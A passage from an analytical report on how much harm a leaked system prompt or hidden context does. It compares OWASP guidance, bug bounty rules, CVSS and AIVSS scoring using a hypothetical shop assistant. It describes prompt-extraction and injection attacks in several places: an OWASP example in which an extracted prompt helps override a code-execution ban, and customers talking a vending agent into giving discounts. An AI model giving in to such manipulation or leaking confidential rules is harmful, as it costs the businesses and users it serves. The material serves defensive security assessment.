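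The same paper proposes a system that compares each message with a database of known scams that staff can update without retraining the model. A leaked rule is useful only until the company changes it. An insurer that revises its criteria every week therefore has less to lose from a leak than one that has used the same threshold for five years.

### Legal duties and trade secrets

The law sometimes requires people to keep another person's limit secret. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, someone who acts for another must keep that person's confidences. Liu judged the negotiating agents against this duty and others. It is less certain what a user could claim from a company whose AI agent revealed a limit, and Anthropic wrote in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't yet exist. A human broker who used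 such an agent would presumably owe the client confidentiality, so a leak that would cost a private seller $1,000 could also get the broker sued.

The prompt may also be valuable as a product. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025 for allegedly extracting its system prompt. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quotes a Pathway co-founder as seeking the full prompt with its examples. According to JD Supra, OpenEvidence also called the prompt an extremely valuable asset for any AI company in the complaint, and Pathway replied that questioning a public product was lawful reverse engineering. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Pathway also allegedly used stolen medical credentials to get in, which, if true, would weaken the argument that the access was public.

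The suit ended before a court settled the matter. OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025 because Doximity, another company it was suing, had bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same claims against Doximity. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the case as perhaps the most closely watched trade-secret suit in Massachusetts.

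The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether a prompt can still be a trade secret if the model gives it out freely. American federal law protects information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even an instruction telling the model not to reveal its prompt might help a company show that it took such steps. Developers of multi-agent systems might also show this by letting customers see only the final agent's output, a practice Wang and colleagues describe.

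An assessor should rate this commercial loss separately from harm to users, because the two affect different people. If a competitor copies OpenEvidence's prompt, the doctors who use the product and their patients lose nothing directly. If a buyer reads the van seller's reserve price, the seller loses money, but no competitor gains a design worth copying. With a single combined rating, a company could present damage to its own business as danger to the public, or dismiss a user's loss because its own business was unharmed.

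## Whether the leak itself is the security flaw

Security specialists disagree about whether a leaked system prompt is a flaw in itself or only exposes existing flaws. If the leak is the flaw, a company should rewrite the leaked text and train the model not to reveal its prompt. If the leak only exposes existing flaws, that work is mostly wasted, and the company should move its passwords and permission checks out of the prompt.

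### OWASP's case against blaming the leak

In its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP wrote that disclosure of the prompt "does not present the real risk". It blamed two mistakes by developers: storing sensitive data such as passwords in the prompt, and letting the model decide what each user is allowed to do. A developer who has made neither mistake should lose little when the prompt leaks.

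In one of OWASP's example attacks, a system prompt forbids a model to run code. An attacker extracts the prompt, then uses prompt injection to override the ban and run code remotely. This works only if the agent has a tool for running code and nothing but the prompt stops it from using that tool. Removing the tool prevents the attack even if the prompt leaks. If the tool stays, an attacker can try to get the agent to run code without ever having seen the ban.

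Agents can also lose money without any leak. Willison (2025) discusses Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small vending business in Anthropic's office. Customers used the office chat system to talk it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. The agent set its own prices and no software enforced a minimum, so hiding its instructions would not have protected the business.

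OWASP's entry tells developers not to consider the prompt a secret, but it also warns that a prompt may reveal decision-making processes "that should be kept confidential". These statements are consistent only if confidential material never goes into the prompt, which is OWASP's first recommendation. That recommendation helps a developer who is still writing the prompt, but not an insurer whose fraud threshold has already leaked.

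### Kerckhoffs's principle

OWASP's position applies an old rule of cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that an army would come to no harm if the enemy captured it. Another was that the key, the short piece of information the correspondents share, should be easy to remember and change. Many people handle a cipher system, and any of them may be captured or bribed. Replacing the system is slow, while the few people who know the key can change it the same day.

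Cryptographers call the first requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. More generally, it is the advice to avoid "security by obscurity". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) connects this advice with OWASP's guidance on hidden context.

In an AI agent, the system prompt corresponds to the design, because all customers usually share the same one. The customer's login and the shop's passwords correspond to the key. If a login leaks, the shop can cancel it without affecting anyone else's. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the shop should build its assistant so that a customer who reads the whole prompt still cannot access other customers' orders.

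The comparison is weaker for rules that depend on secrecy. A fraud threshold is useful because few people know it, and the insurer can change it overnight, so it is more like a key than part of the design. Kerckhoffs wanted armies to guard their keys, so his principle gives no reason to publish the threshold, but it does give a reason to store it somewhere safer than a prompt.

A prompt is also much easier to replace than an army's cipher, but Xie, Liu and colleagues' experiment on simulated coding agents suggested that a rewritten prompt may protect little.

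### What a leak reveals in Deployment C

Deployment C, in which the shop's order and payment systems check every request themselves, follows OWASP's advice.

Suppose a customer persuades the model to give a $900 refund. The model calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. Regardless of whether the model believes the customer's story, the payment system takes the customer's identity from the website's login, checks that the order belongs to that customer, and compares the amount with the $200 limit. Because $900 is over the limit, the system holds the refund until an employee approves it.

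The security of refunds also depends on where the tool gets the customer's identity. If the refund tool let the model fill in a customer number, someone could claim to be another customer and persuade the model to enter that person's number. A leaked tool definition would reveal this parameter. The shop's rules would appear to be enforced outside the model, but they would still depend on a customer number supplied by the model.

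The table shows what a customer who has read the leaked paragraph could try in the two deployments that can issue refunds.

| Attempt | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a $900 refund | The shop pays if the model agrees | An employee decides |
| Ask for a neighbour's order | The customer sees it if the model agrees | The order system returns nothing |
| Claim $200 for an undamaged lamp | The shop pays if the model believes it | The shop pays if the model believes it |

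In Deployment C, the first two attempts fail whether or not the customer has read the prompt, so the leak adds no harm through them. It can still help the customer with the third. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the leak cost the shop $10,000. Every claim in that example was for $200, and the payment system would let all of them through.

Even there, the leak is worth less than the $10,000 to dishonest customers. A customer can ask the assistant whether a $250 refund would need approval, then ask about $150, and learn the limit in a few minutes. If most dishonest customers would do this, the shop would have lost most of the money even without the leak. The shop would probably print the limit in its returns policy if it wanted honest customers to know how quickly they will be paid.

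In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026), Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list, recommends several such measures. He advises developers to use read-only tools instead of general connectors, send requests under the user's own limited identity, enforce policy in software between the model and other systems, and require human approval for anything hard to reverse. Wilson is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but none of these measures requires buying a special product.

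Ordinary software can't enforce every rule. It can compare $900 with $200, but it can't tell whether a lamp is broken or whether an answer amounts to medical advice. OWASP suggests that an independent system inspect the model's output for such things. That system will often be another model, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* objects that an attacker can manipulate the second model too. OWASP's argument is therefore strongest for rules about access and amounts. The model still has to help enforce rules that need judgement, and an attacker who has read those rules may be better at getting round them.

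### The case for keeping prompts secret

Researchers who study extraction take leaks more seriously. Zheng and colleagues call the confidentiality of coding agents' hidden instructions "a first-order security concern", because people increasingly give these agents access to sensitive code and the power to run commands. Sahu and colleagues consider confidentiality essential to the security of any application built on a language model, and even more important for agents, whose prompts often contain tool descriptions, workflows and access policies as well as rules of behaviour.

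Both papers measured how readily instructions leak, which doesn't show how much harm follows. The best evidence of harm comes from Xie, Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which the full hidden instructions raised an attack's average success rate from 20% to 70%. This suggests that a leak can do harm even when the prompt contains no password.

OWASP and these researchers disagree less than their wording suggests, because OWASP's advice is about what a developer should fix and the researchers' findings are about what helps an attacker. A leak can triple an attack's success rate even when the right fix is to stop the agent from running commands that a stranger has chosen.

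They disagree in practice when a developer can't make that repair. A shop can remove code execution from its assistant and lose nothing, but a coding agent has to run code. Its developer can add checks and approvals, but some risk will remain, and hiding the instructions may reduce it. Secrecy would help most in products like these, but their instructions are also among the hardest to hide, because outsiders can often read them in the software itself.

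Defenders of secrecy can also argue that it slows attackers down. According to Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, attackers often begin by working out what an assistant can do, which tools it has and what it refuses. Meiri, who leads a research team at the internet security company Akamai, writes that this reconnaissance turns a generic attack into a targeted one. It also gives the company running the assistant a chance to notice the attacker, and SecureFlag recommends limiting how often a user can send requests, partly to allow more time for this. Akamai is adding a detector for such questions to a product it sells, which is a reason to treat its account of the danger with some caution.

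Keeping the prompt secret usually delays an attacker only briefly, since one message was enough to extract it from many of the models in Nevan. The delay ends permanently once an attacker publishes the prompt. Secrecy is more useful when few people can reach the agent or its prompt changes often.

A company can keep a prompt private and still check refunds in the payment system, but a developer who trusts the secrecy may leave out the check. OWASP warns against this mistake when it says the prompt should not serve as a security control. The warning doesn't rule out withholding the text for other reasons.

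Rules that depend on secrecy, such as the van's reserve price, are the clearest exception to OWASP's argument. The developer made the first mistake by putting the price in the prompt, but the leak caused the damage, and an assessor who blamed only "the underlying elements", in OWASP's phrase, would miss that. Serpa and colleagues offer a more careful rule, that the content of a leaked prompt may be harmless and its value to an attacker is the privileged information it contains.

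### How much probing reveals without a leak

OWASP also argues that hiding a prompt's exact wording achieves little, because attackers can work out "many of the guardrails and formatting restrictions" by using the application and watching the results. OWASP gives no measurements to support this, and the claim doesn't cover everything a prompt may contain.

For those two kinds of content, the claim is almost certainly right. Users see the format in every answer, and they learn about a refusal rule when they run into it. Meiri reports a similar pattern in more than 170 real assistants, which might resist a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal their capabilities, limits or connected tools. He gives no figure for how often this happened.

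Probing a model can reveal its hidden instructions, but an example from August 2025 shows that it can depend on an earlier leak. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to have its own hidden prompt even when a developer supplied another, and it strongly resisted revealing the text. Someone nevertheless extracted a version that contained the unusual word "oververbosity" and a setting of 3 out of 10. When Willison asked the model to explain its oververbosity settings, it answered that it was set to be concise, at about 3 out of 10. He knew to ask about this only because of the leak. He could not confirm the extracted text, though he thought it was probably accurate.

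Probing works less well on other content. JustAsk obtained detailed rules from only 29% of the models it questioned. Li and colleagues criticise earlier extraction research for treating prompts as simple text, when an agent's prompt may resemble a program, with complex logic and tool definitions. In their tests, length, structure and hidden output all made extraction harder, so someone who probes a commercial agent will probably learn its general purpose but miss many of its exact terms.

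The risk of probing also varies. The shop's customer can safely ask about refund limits, but a dishonest claimant at the insurer has to test the threshold with false claims and may be caught.

Some content in a prompt may never show in an agent's behaviour, such as a password or a list of the patterns that a fraud detector tends to miss. In these cases the leaked text gives the attacker nearly everything, and OWASP's argument from probing does not apply.

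### The change of August 2026

OWASP's 2026 edition keeps the central argument but widens the entry from the system prompt to all hidden context and renames it Hidden Context Exposure. In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP tells developers to work on "the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat nothing in it as secret. SC Media adds that developers should never rely on hidden context alone to control who may do what.

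The new entry gives leaks a clearer role in causing harm. Invicti explains that a leak makes other risks worse, because an attacker who knows an agent's rules can make prompt injection more precise, and one who knows its tools has more ways to exploit excessive agency. Leaking a password from the hidden context counts as a disclosure of sensitive information in its own right. The new entry is closer to the researchers' position than the 2025 one was, though OWASP's advice on what to fix has hardly changed.

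Invicti reports that disclosure at the critical end of the entry's severity scale can lead to remote code execution or the theft of large amounts of data. An outsider can do these things only with something beyond the text, either a password that works elsewhere or an agent with powerful tools. The scale therefore depends on the deployment, even where it seems to grade only the content of the prompt. SecureFlag also comes close to the idea of added harm when it says that exposure matters for security if it reveals details that "materially increase attacker capability".

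The ranking changed too. The table gives both editions.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 |
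| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Hidden context exposure fell one place in OWASP's ranking because two risks rose past it and one fell below it. This is weak evidence that OWASP's contributors worry less about leaks, since the change is small and the entry now covers more than it did. The rise of excessive agency is more informative because both the vote and the record of incidents supported it, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

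OWASP used incident data for the first time in this edition. It collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them. This data received a quarter of the weight, and a vote by practitioners received the rest. Incident counts can mislead. On that data alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to block injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. Harmful leaks may also be undercounted because a company that loses money to an attack may never learn that the attacker had read its prompt.

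Deployment C removes the causes that OWASP gives for excessive agency. HackerDNA illustrates them with a tool for reading documents that can also delete them, a read-only feature that logs in with an account allowed to change data, and an irreversible action that no person approves. OWASP recommends using fewer tools and limiting what each one can do and what it has permission to reach. The project leads summarise the aim of the whole list as building a system in which "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Kerckhoffs likewise wanted nothing important to break when a cipher was captured.

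In this list, OWASP treats the model as one component of an application, which limits the list's use for agents. Once the model can call tools, remember earlier sessions and trigger further events, its risks belong to a second list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. A team assessing a leak from an agent therefore needs both lists, the first for the exposure and the second for much of what an attacker could do with it.

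### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for some of their products. They presumably would not do this if they thought reading the prompts made their chatbots easy to abuse. Igor Babuschkin of xAI gave a reason in a post he later deleted, saying that users should be able to see what the company asks its chatbot, Grok, to do.

Events in July 2025 showed both the value and the weakness of publishing system prompts. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed several instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". According to Willison, that instruction was missing from the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders could not have found it there. A few days later, Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and xAI published the new instructions it had written to stop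 this. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, since its manual process had failed.

OpenAI was less consistent in 2025. Willison found that he could get the full instructions for ChatGPT's study mode just by asking, and he concluded that OpenAI mostly didn't try to hide its prompts. Two and a half weeks later, he found that GPT-5 resisted discussing its hidden prompt. He objected that developers who build on a model should know everything that goes into it. When the prompt is hidden, they can't easily tell whether a strange answer comes from their own instructions or from OpenAI's.

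Published prompts support OWASP's position for chatbots but are weaker evidence about agents. In the five Anthropic prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared with leaked versions, the published text left out most of the material on tools, the material that helps an attacker most. Companies may omit it for convenience, and hiding it has not always worked. In June 2025, Willison obtained the instructions for a new Claude feature from the tool descriptions in the system prompt and remarked that they were easy to leak.

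### Bug bounty and severity rules

A company's bug bounty programme also shows whether it considers a leaked prompt a security flaw. These programmes pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately, and their rules have to state whether an extracted prompt qualifies.

In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft writes that extracting or reconstructing a service's system prompt, by any method, "is not considered to be a vulnerability". It rates prompt injections by their effect. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is critical if it needs no action from the user, and "important", one level lower, if the user has to click something. Extracting another user's input is important if the input is confidential and low if it is general or public.

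These rules fit Microsoft's critical rating for the Copilot Studio attack. The theft of customer records justified the rating, but the list of tools that the researchers extracted before that would not have counted by itself.

Google (2023) took a middle position in its reward criteria for AI products. Prompt extraction is in scope only when the extracted text contains sensitive information, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same condition. Google also applies the logic of added harm to a whole product by excluding uses of AI that do nothing harmful beyond what other tools already allow.

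Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes for many companies, gives system prompt leakage a much higher starting rating. Its taxonomy ranks flaws from P1, the most severe, to P5. Docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, a software package that contains a copy of the taxonomy, lists system prompt leakage as P2 by default. Running code inside a restricted container has the same rating, and leaking a key is rated one step higher.

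| Rules | The shop's four sentences leak | A prompt containing a working password leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Not a vulnerability | The prompt doesn't count, but the password might under other rules |
| Google | Out of scope, unless the refund limit is sensitive | In scope |
| Bugcrowd | Priority 2 by default | Priority 1 by default, as a leaked key |

The difference probably arises because Microsoft and Google wrote their rules for their own products and can find out what else protects them. Bugcrowd has to supply a starting point for companies it knows less about, some of which may well keep passwords in their prompts. It describes its ratings as a baseline that a complex application or an unusual impact can change, and it encourages researchers to argue for a different rating. The default is still hard to justify for the shop's assistant, because a company that accepted it without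 question would treat a leaked instruction to be friendly and brief as a serious incident.

None of these rules for prompt extraction depends on what the agent can do. Microsoft's and Google's rules for prompt injection come closer, because they depend on whether an attack changes something in the victim's account or affects decisions about the victim. A researcher who reports a leaked prompt to either company therefore has a stronger case if they show what the leak made possible. HackerDNA gives similar advice for bug bounties in general, noting that many programmes accept prompt injection only with proof of impact on a connected system.

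### The Open WebUI advisory

In July 2026, by contrast, a public advisory recorded the exposure of system prompts in Open WebUI as a medium-severity vulnerability, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026). Open WebUI lets an organisation run a chat interface for AI models on its own servers. An administrator can set up models with their own system prompts, and the vulnerability exposed those prompts to the ordinary users who chat with the models.

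When an ordinary user logged in, the program automatically requested the list of available models, and the server's reply included each model's full system prompt. A user could read them all by looking at the traffic between the browser and the server, without persuading a model to reveal anything. Version 0.8.9 fixed the flaw, which affected all earlier versions. The advisory recommends that the server send ordinary users only the model's name and other harmless details.

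The advisory cites OWASP's 2025 entry, in which OWASP says that disclosure is not the real risk. Classifying this leak as a security flaw is still reasonable because it was an ordinary access control failure that had little to do with AI. The program distinguished between administrators and ordinary users, but sent ordinary users something that only administrators were meant to see. Developers can't guarantee that a model won't reveal its instructions, but they can stop a server from sending them out, as a software update did here.

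Open WebUI's developers also couldn't know what each administrator had written. A prompt might contain only a friendly greeting or, despite advice against it, a database password. Microsoft, by contrast, writes the prompts for its own services, and its rule would exclude even a leak of this kind. The claim about impact is more doubtful. According to the advisory, users could learn about the system's capabilities, get around restrictions and manipulate the model's output, but whether they could do any of this would depend on the prompt and on what the model was connected to.

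Whether a leak counts as a vulnerability is starting to have legal consequences in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities when someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. A vulnerability like Open WebUI's in a commercial product could plausibly trigger this duty. But Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. A shop that buys a sound product but relies on the wording of a prompt to limit refunds has probably created a more expensive problem, which the reporting duty would not cover.

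## How severity scores account for the deployment

Companies with more flaws than they can fix at once usually rank them by a severity score. The most widely used, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It can include facts about the deployment, but most published scores leave them out. OWASP's AIVSS raises a CVSS score according to what the agent can do. It always includes some facts about the deployment, yet it can rate a leak from the shop's question-answering assistant as worse than a leak from one that pays refunds.

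### How CVSS works

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the 11 questions a scorer answers to get a flaw's base score in version 4.0, the current one. Five concern how hard the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, whether it works only under particular conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. The other six concern impact. The scorer rates how much the flaw can reveal information (confidentiality), let someone alter it (integrity) and stop a system from working (availability), each as high, low or none. The scorer does this once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, which the attacker can harm through it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* explains that these separate ratings replaced a vaguer metric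 called Scope.

If a customer of Deployment B persuades the assistant to pay a $900 refund, the assistant is the vulnerable system, and the payment system is a subsequent system whose integrity suffers. If the customer only extracts the four sentences, the assistant loses a little confidentiality and the payment system is unaffected. OWASP tells AIVSS assessors to rate subsequent impact by all the systems that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. This advice suits an injection that takes control of the agent, but extraction doesn't give anyone control, so an assessor who applies the advice to a leak will count harm that only a further attack could do.

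According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, a flaw's base score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the environments in which people run the software. Organisations can then adjust the score with threat metrics, which record whether attackers have a working exploit, and environmental metrics, which record local conditions. The environmental metrics let an organisation state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the affected system, and replace any base answer that is wrong for its own installation. In Deployment C, for example, the shop could change the integrity impact of a $900 refund request to "none", because its payment system holds the money.

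Only the organisation that runs the software can supply the environmental metrics, as Rapid7 (2023) points out, and doing so takes time it may prefer to spend on other work. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes base scores and leaves the environmental ones to its readers. When nobody fills in the metrics, CVSS version 4.0 assumes the values that give the highest severity, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). People who look up a flaw in a public database therefore usually see a score that doesn't account for the deployment.

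### One score for every Open WebUI prompt

The Open WebUI advisory describes a server that sent administrators' system prompts to ordinary users. It has a score of 6.5 (medium) in OSV's record. The scorer used CVSS 3.1, an older version that many databases still use, and rated the confidentiality impact high and the other impacts none. The formula uses the scorer's answers to calculate one number for exploitability (2.84 here) and another for impact (3.60), then adds them and rounds up to 6.5.

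The scorer set this number without knowing what any prompt contained, so "high" is defensible as a worst case but far too high for a harmless prompt. An administrator who knows the prompts could correct the score. The table shows the CVSS 3.1 score after each of four possible corrections.

| Administrator's correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the published score) | 6.5 |
| Confidentiality matters greatly for this system | 8.3 |
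| Confidentiality matters little for this system | 4.7 |
| The prompts reveal only minor restricted information | 4.3 |
| The prompts reveal nothing restricted | 0 |

The environmental metrics can therefore partly reflect an agent's purpose. An insurer could rate confidentiality as very important for its fraud screener, and a recipe site could rate it as unimportant for its assistant. Few people will see either adjusted score, because the advisory sent to everyone lists 6.5.

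CVSS's assumption about what attackers know also suits ordinary software better than leaked instructions. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the target's weaknesses, including its general configuration and default defences. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle and stops companies from lowering a score by claiming that nobody will find the flaw. But a scorer who treats the system prompt as part of the general configuration will rate every later attack as if the prompt had already leaked. The leak's own score then can't include the harm it adds by helping later attackers, only the loss of confidentiality.

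### Different scores for the same flaw

Scorers can disagree widely about a flaw that includes a prompt leak, as they did with EmailGPT, an AI email service. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (2024), anyone with access to the service could make it reveal its built-in system prompts or follow unwanted instructions. The entry has had at least three severity scores.

| Source of the score | CVSS version | Score | Main assumptions |
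|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, which issued the entry | 3.1 | 6.5 (medium) | The attacker is on a nearby network and only reads data |
| NVD, as recorded by Aqua Security | 3.1 | 9.1 (critical) | The attacker is anywhere on the internet and can also stop the service |
| CVE Find | 4.0 | 8.5 (high) | The attacker is on a nearby network |

The 9.1 comes from Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) and the 8.5 from CVE Find's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024). Enginsight's *CVE-2024-5184* gives the NVD's score as 6.5, so the NVD has probably changed its score. The two version 3.1 scores differ because the scorers disagreed about where the attacker could be and whether the attack could stop the service. The public description omits what the prompts contained and what the service could do to a user's mailbox, so a reader can't tell which score is right.

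*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of why scorers disagree, describes a similar problem in conventional software. One catalogue entry can cover several attacks of different difficulty and impact. One issuing organisation scored the attack with the highest impact, while others may combine all the attacks in one assessment. The study concludes that both scores may be correct unless the entry gives more information. EmailGPT's entry also combines a leak with a takeover, so its score is a poor precedent for a prompt leak alone.

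### How AIVSS raises a CVSS score

OWASP's AIVSS project released version 0.8 of its scoring system on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and that was still the current version in July (Westcott, 2026, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*). The system treats an agent's capabilities as a multiplier of the severity of ordinary flaws. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The flaw might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but it becomes critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

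An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has a limited form of it and 1 if it has it in full. Two formulas then give the result:

> uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The expression (10 − base) is the gap between the base score and the maximum. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. For an agent with a factor sum of 5, the uplift fills about half of it.

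The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP reasons that attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language, so anyone who sees a demonstration can reuse it with little work.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. Protection counts as strong only if the company has tested it and it works reliably under real conditions. It should also fail closed where possible, so that a broken check blocks the action. Without evidence of this, the assessor uses 1.00.

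AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9, and critical from 9.0. OWASP describes the scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equal.

### Scores for the shop's three deployments

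This table rates the shop's assistants by OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | What raises it | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad or powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language that triggers actions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Context | Decisions based on surrounding information | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varying outcomes for the same input | 0.5 | 1.0 |
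| Opacity | Decisions that are hard to trace | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Work with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own instructions, tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.0** | **5.0** |

Deployment A gets 0 for autonomy and tools because it can't act. Under the rubric, it gets 0.5 for language because it uses ordinary language to answer questions but not to carry out actions. Its other scores of 0.5 are based on the assumption that its answers vary, its logs are incomplete, and it remembers only the current conversation.

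Deployment B gets 1.0 for autonomy because it pays real refunds without a person's approval. It gets 1.0 for language because a customer's words can trigger a payment, and 1.0 for non-determinism because only the prompt's wording restrains the model. Its two tools get 0.5 because they do specific jobs, and its use of a customer's order as context also gets 0.5.

Deployment C gets the same ratings as B and a mitigation factor of 0.67, assuming the shop has tested its checks. An assessor could argue that the checks make C's outcomes less variable and so lower its non-determinism rating to 0.5. But the checks would then reduce the score twice, once through that rating and again through the mitigation factor.

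The base score is harder to settle because it depends on how easily outsiders can extract the prompt and who can try. Two of OWASP's worked examples are similar. In one, which has a base score of 2.1, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, with low impact and high attack complexity. In the other, which has a base score of 5.3, an ordinary logged-in user triggers actions that the agent fails to log, and the only impact is a low one on integrity. A limited leak to a logged-in user should also score 5.3, with the low impact on confidentiality instead. If anyone on the internet can extract the prompt without an account, the base score should be 6.9.

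Deployment B has a base score of 2.1, which is 7.9 below the maximum of 10. Half of that is 3.95, and multiplying by 0.97 gives an uplift of 3.83, so the score is 5.9. The same method gives the other results.

| Base score | A: answers only | B: refunds, rules in the prompt | C: refunds, rules in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.6 (low) | 5.9 (medium) | 4.0 (medium) |
| 5.3 | 6.2 (medium) | 7.6 (high) | 5.1 (medium) |
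| 6.9 | 7.5 (high) | 8.4 (high) | 5.6 (medium) |

A score of 6.9 best fits a public shop assistant that gives up its prompt after one request. The 2.1 score is hard to justify for such a leak because it depends partly on OWASP's statement that the attack needs active user interaction. OWASP says this is because the attacker has to hold a conversation, but CVSS uses that metric for people other than the attacker. High attack complexity is a better argument for the lower score, and a shop could make it if its model had resisted extraction as the newest models did in Nevan.

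### Problems with the formula

The choice of base score can matter more than the deployment. Raising the base from 2.1 to 6.9 adds 3.9 points to Deployment A's score and moves it from low to high severity. Giving the assistant refund and order tools without any checks adds at most 2.3 points in the table, and only 0.9 when the base is 6.9. Two assessors who agree on everything about the agent can rate its severity two bands apart because one thinks the prompt is harder to extract.

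The uplift also can't go below zero, so AIVSS can't reflect that an agent is too limited for a leak to matter. Deployment A's leak added no harm in the earlier example of 1,000 false claims, but with a base of 6.9 it still scores 7.5, which is high. With the same base, the same leak from Deployment C scores 5.6, although C pays refunds and a dishonest customer could use the leaked limit to decide how much to claim. A scores above C for any base over about 2.8.

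An assessor might fix this by treating the absence of tools as a strong mitigation, which would lower A's score to 5.0, below C's. OWASP's rubric doesn't clearly allow that, because the mitigation factor describes protections that someone has put in place and tested, and the tools factor already lowers A's score for having no tools.

An earlier version of AIVSS, version 0.5, could lower a score below the base. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Version 0.5 averaged the base score and the factor sum, then applied the multipliers. With a base of 6.9, Deployment A would get 4.3 and Deployment B 5.8. The old formula had the opposite weakness, because it lowered the score of a serious flaw in a simple agent.

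The change of formula alone can move a threat into a different severity band. Aviv and colleagues rated one threat, in which an attacker feeds the shopping agent false information before the user signs a payment, at 7.2 (high), based on a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. The version 0.8 formula gives 9.4 (critical) for the same inputs. A company that compares scores from different years needs to know which version produced each one.

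AIVSS gives its ten factors equal weight, although they describe very different things. Letting Deployment B remember customers between visits would raise its persistence factor by half a point, and giving it broad control of the shop's cloud servers would raise its tools factor by half a point. Either change would increase the score by the same amount. In OWASP's example with a base of 2.1, the assistant has no relevant tools and the attack only produces inaccurate answers, but it scores 7.1 (high), mainly because of its long-term memory, its opacity and its ability to change its own goals. Deployment B can pay out money, and it scores 5.9 with the same base.

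Tools can also count twice. CVSS version 4.0 includes harm to subsequent systems in the base score, and OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the agent's tools can reach when they rate that harm. The tools factor then adds to the uplift for the same reach. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connections to internal development systems help raise the base to 9.4, and the agent also gets full marks for tools and for work with other agents. The double counting changes little there because the score can rise by only another 0.6 points, but it has more effect when the base is in the middle of the scale.

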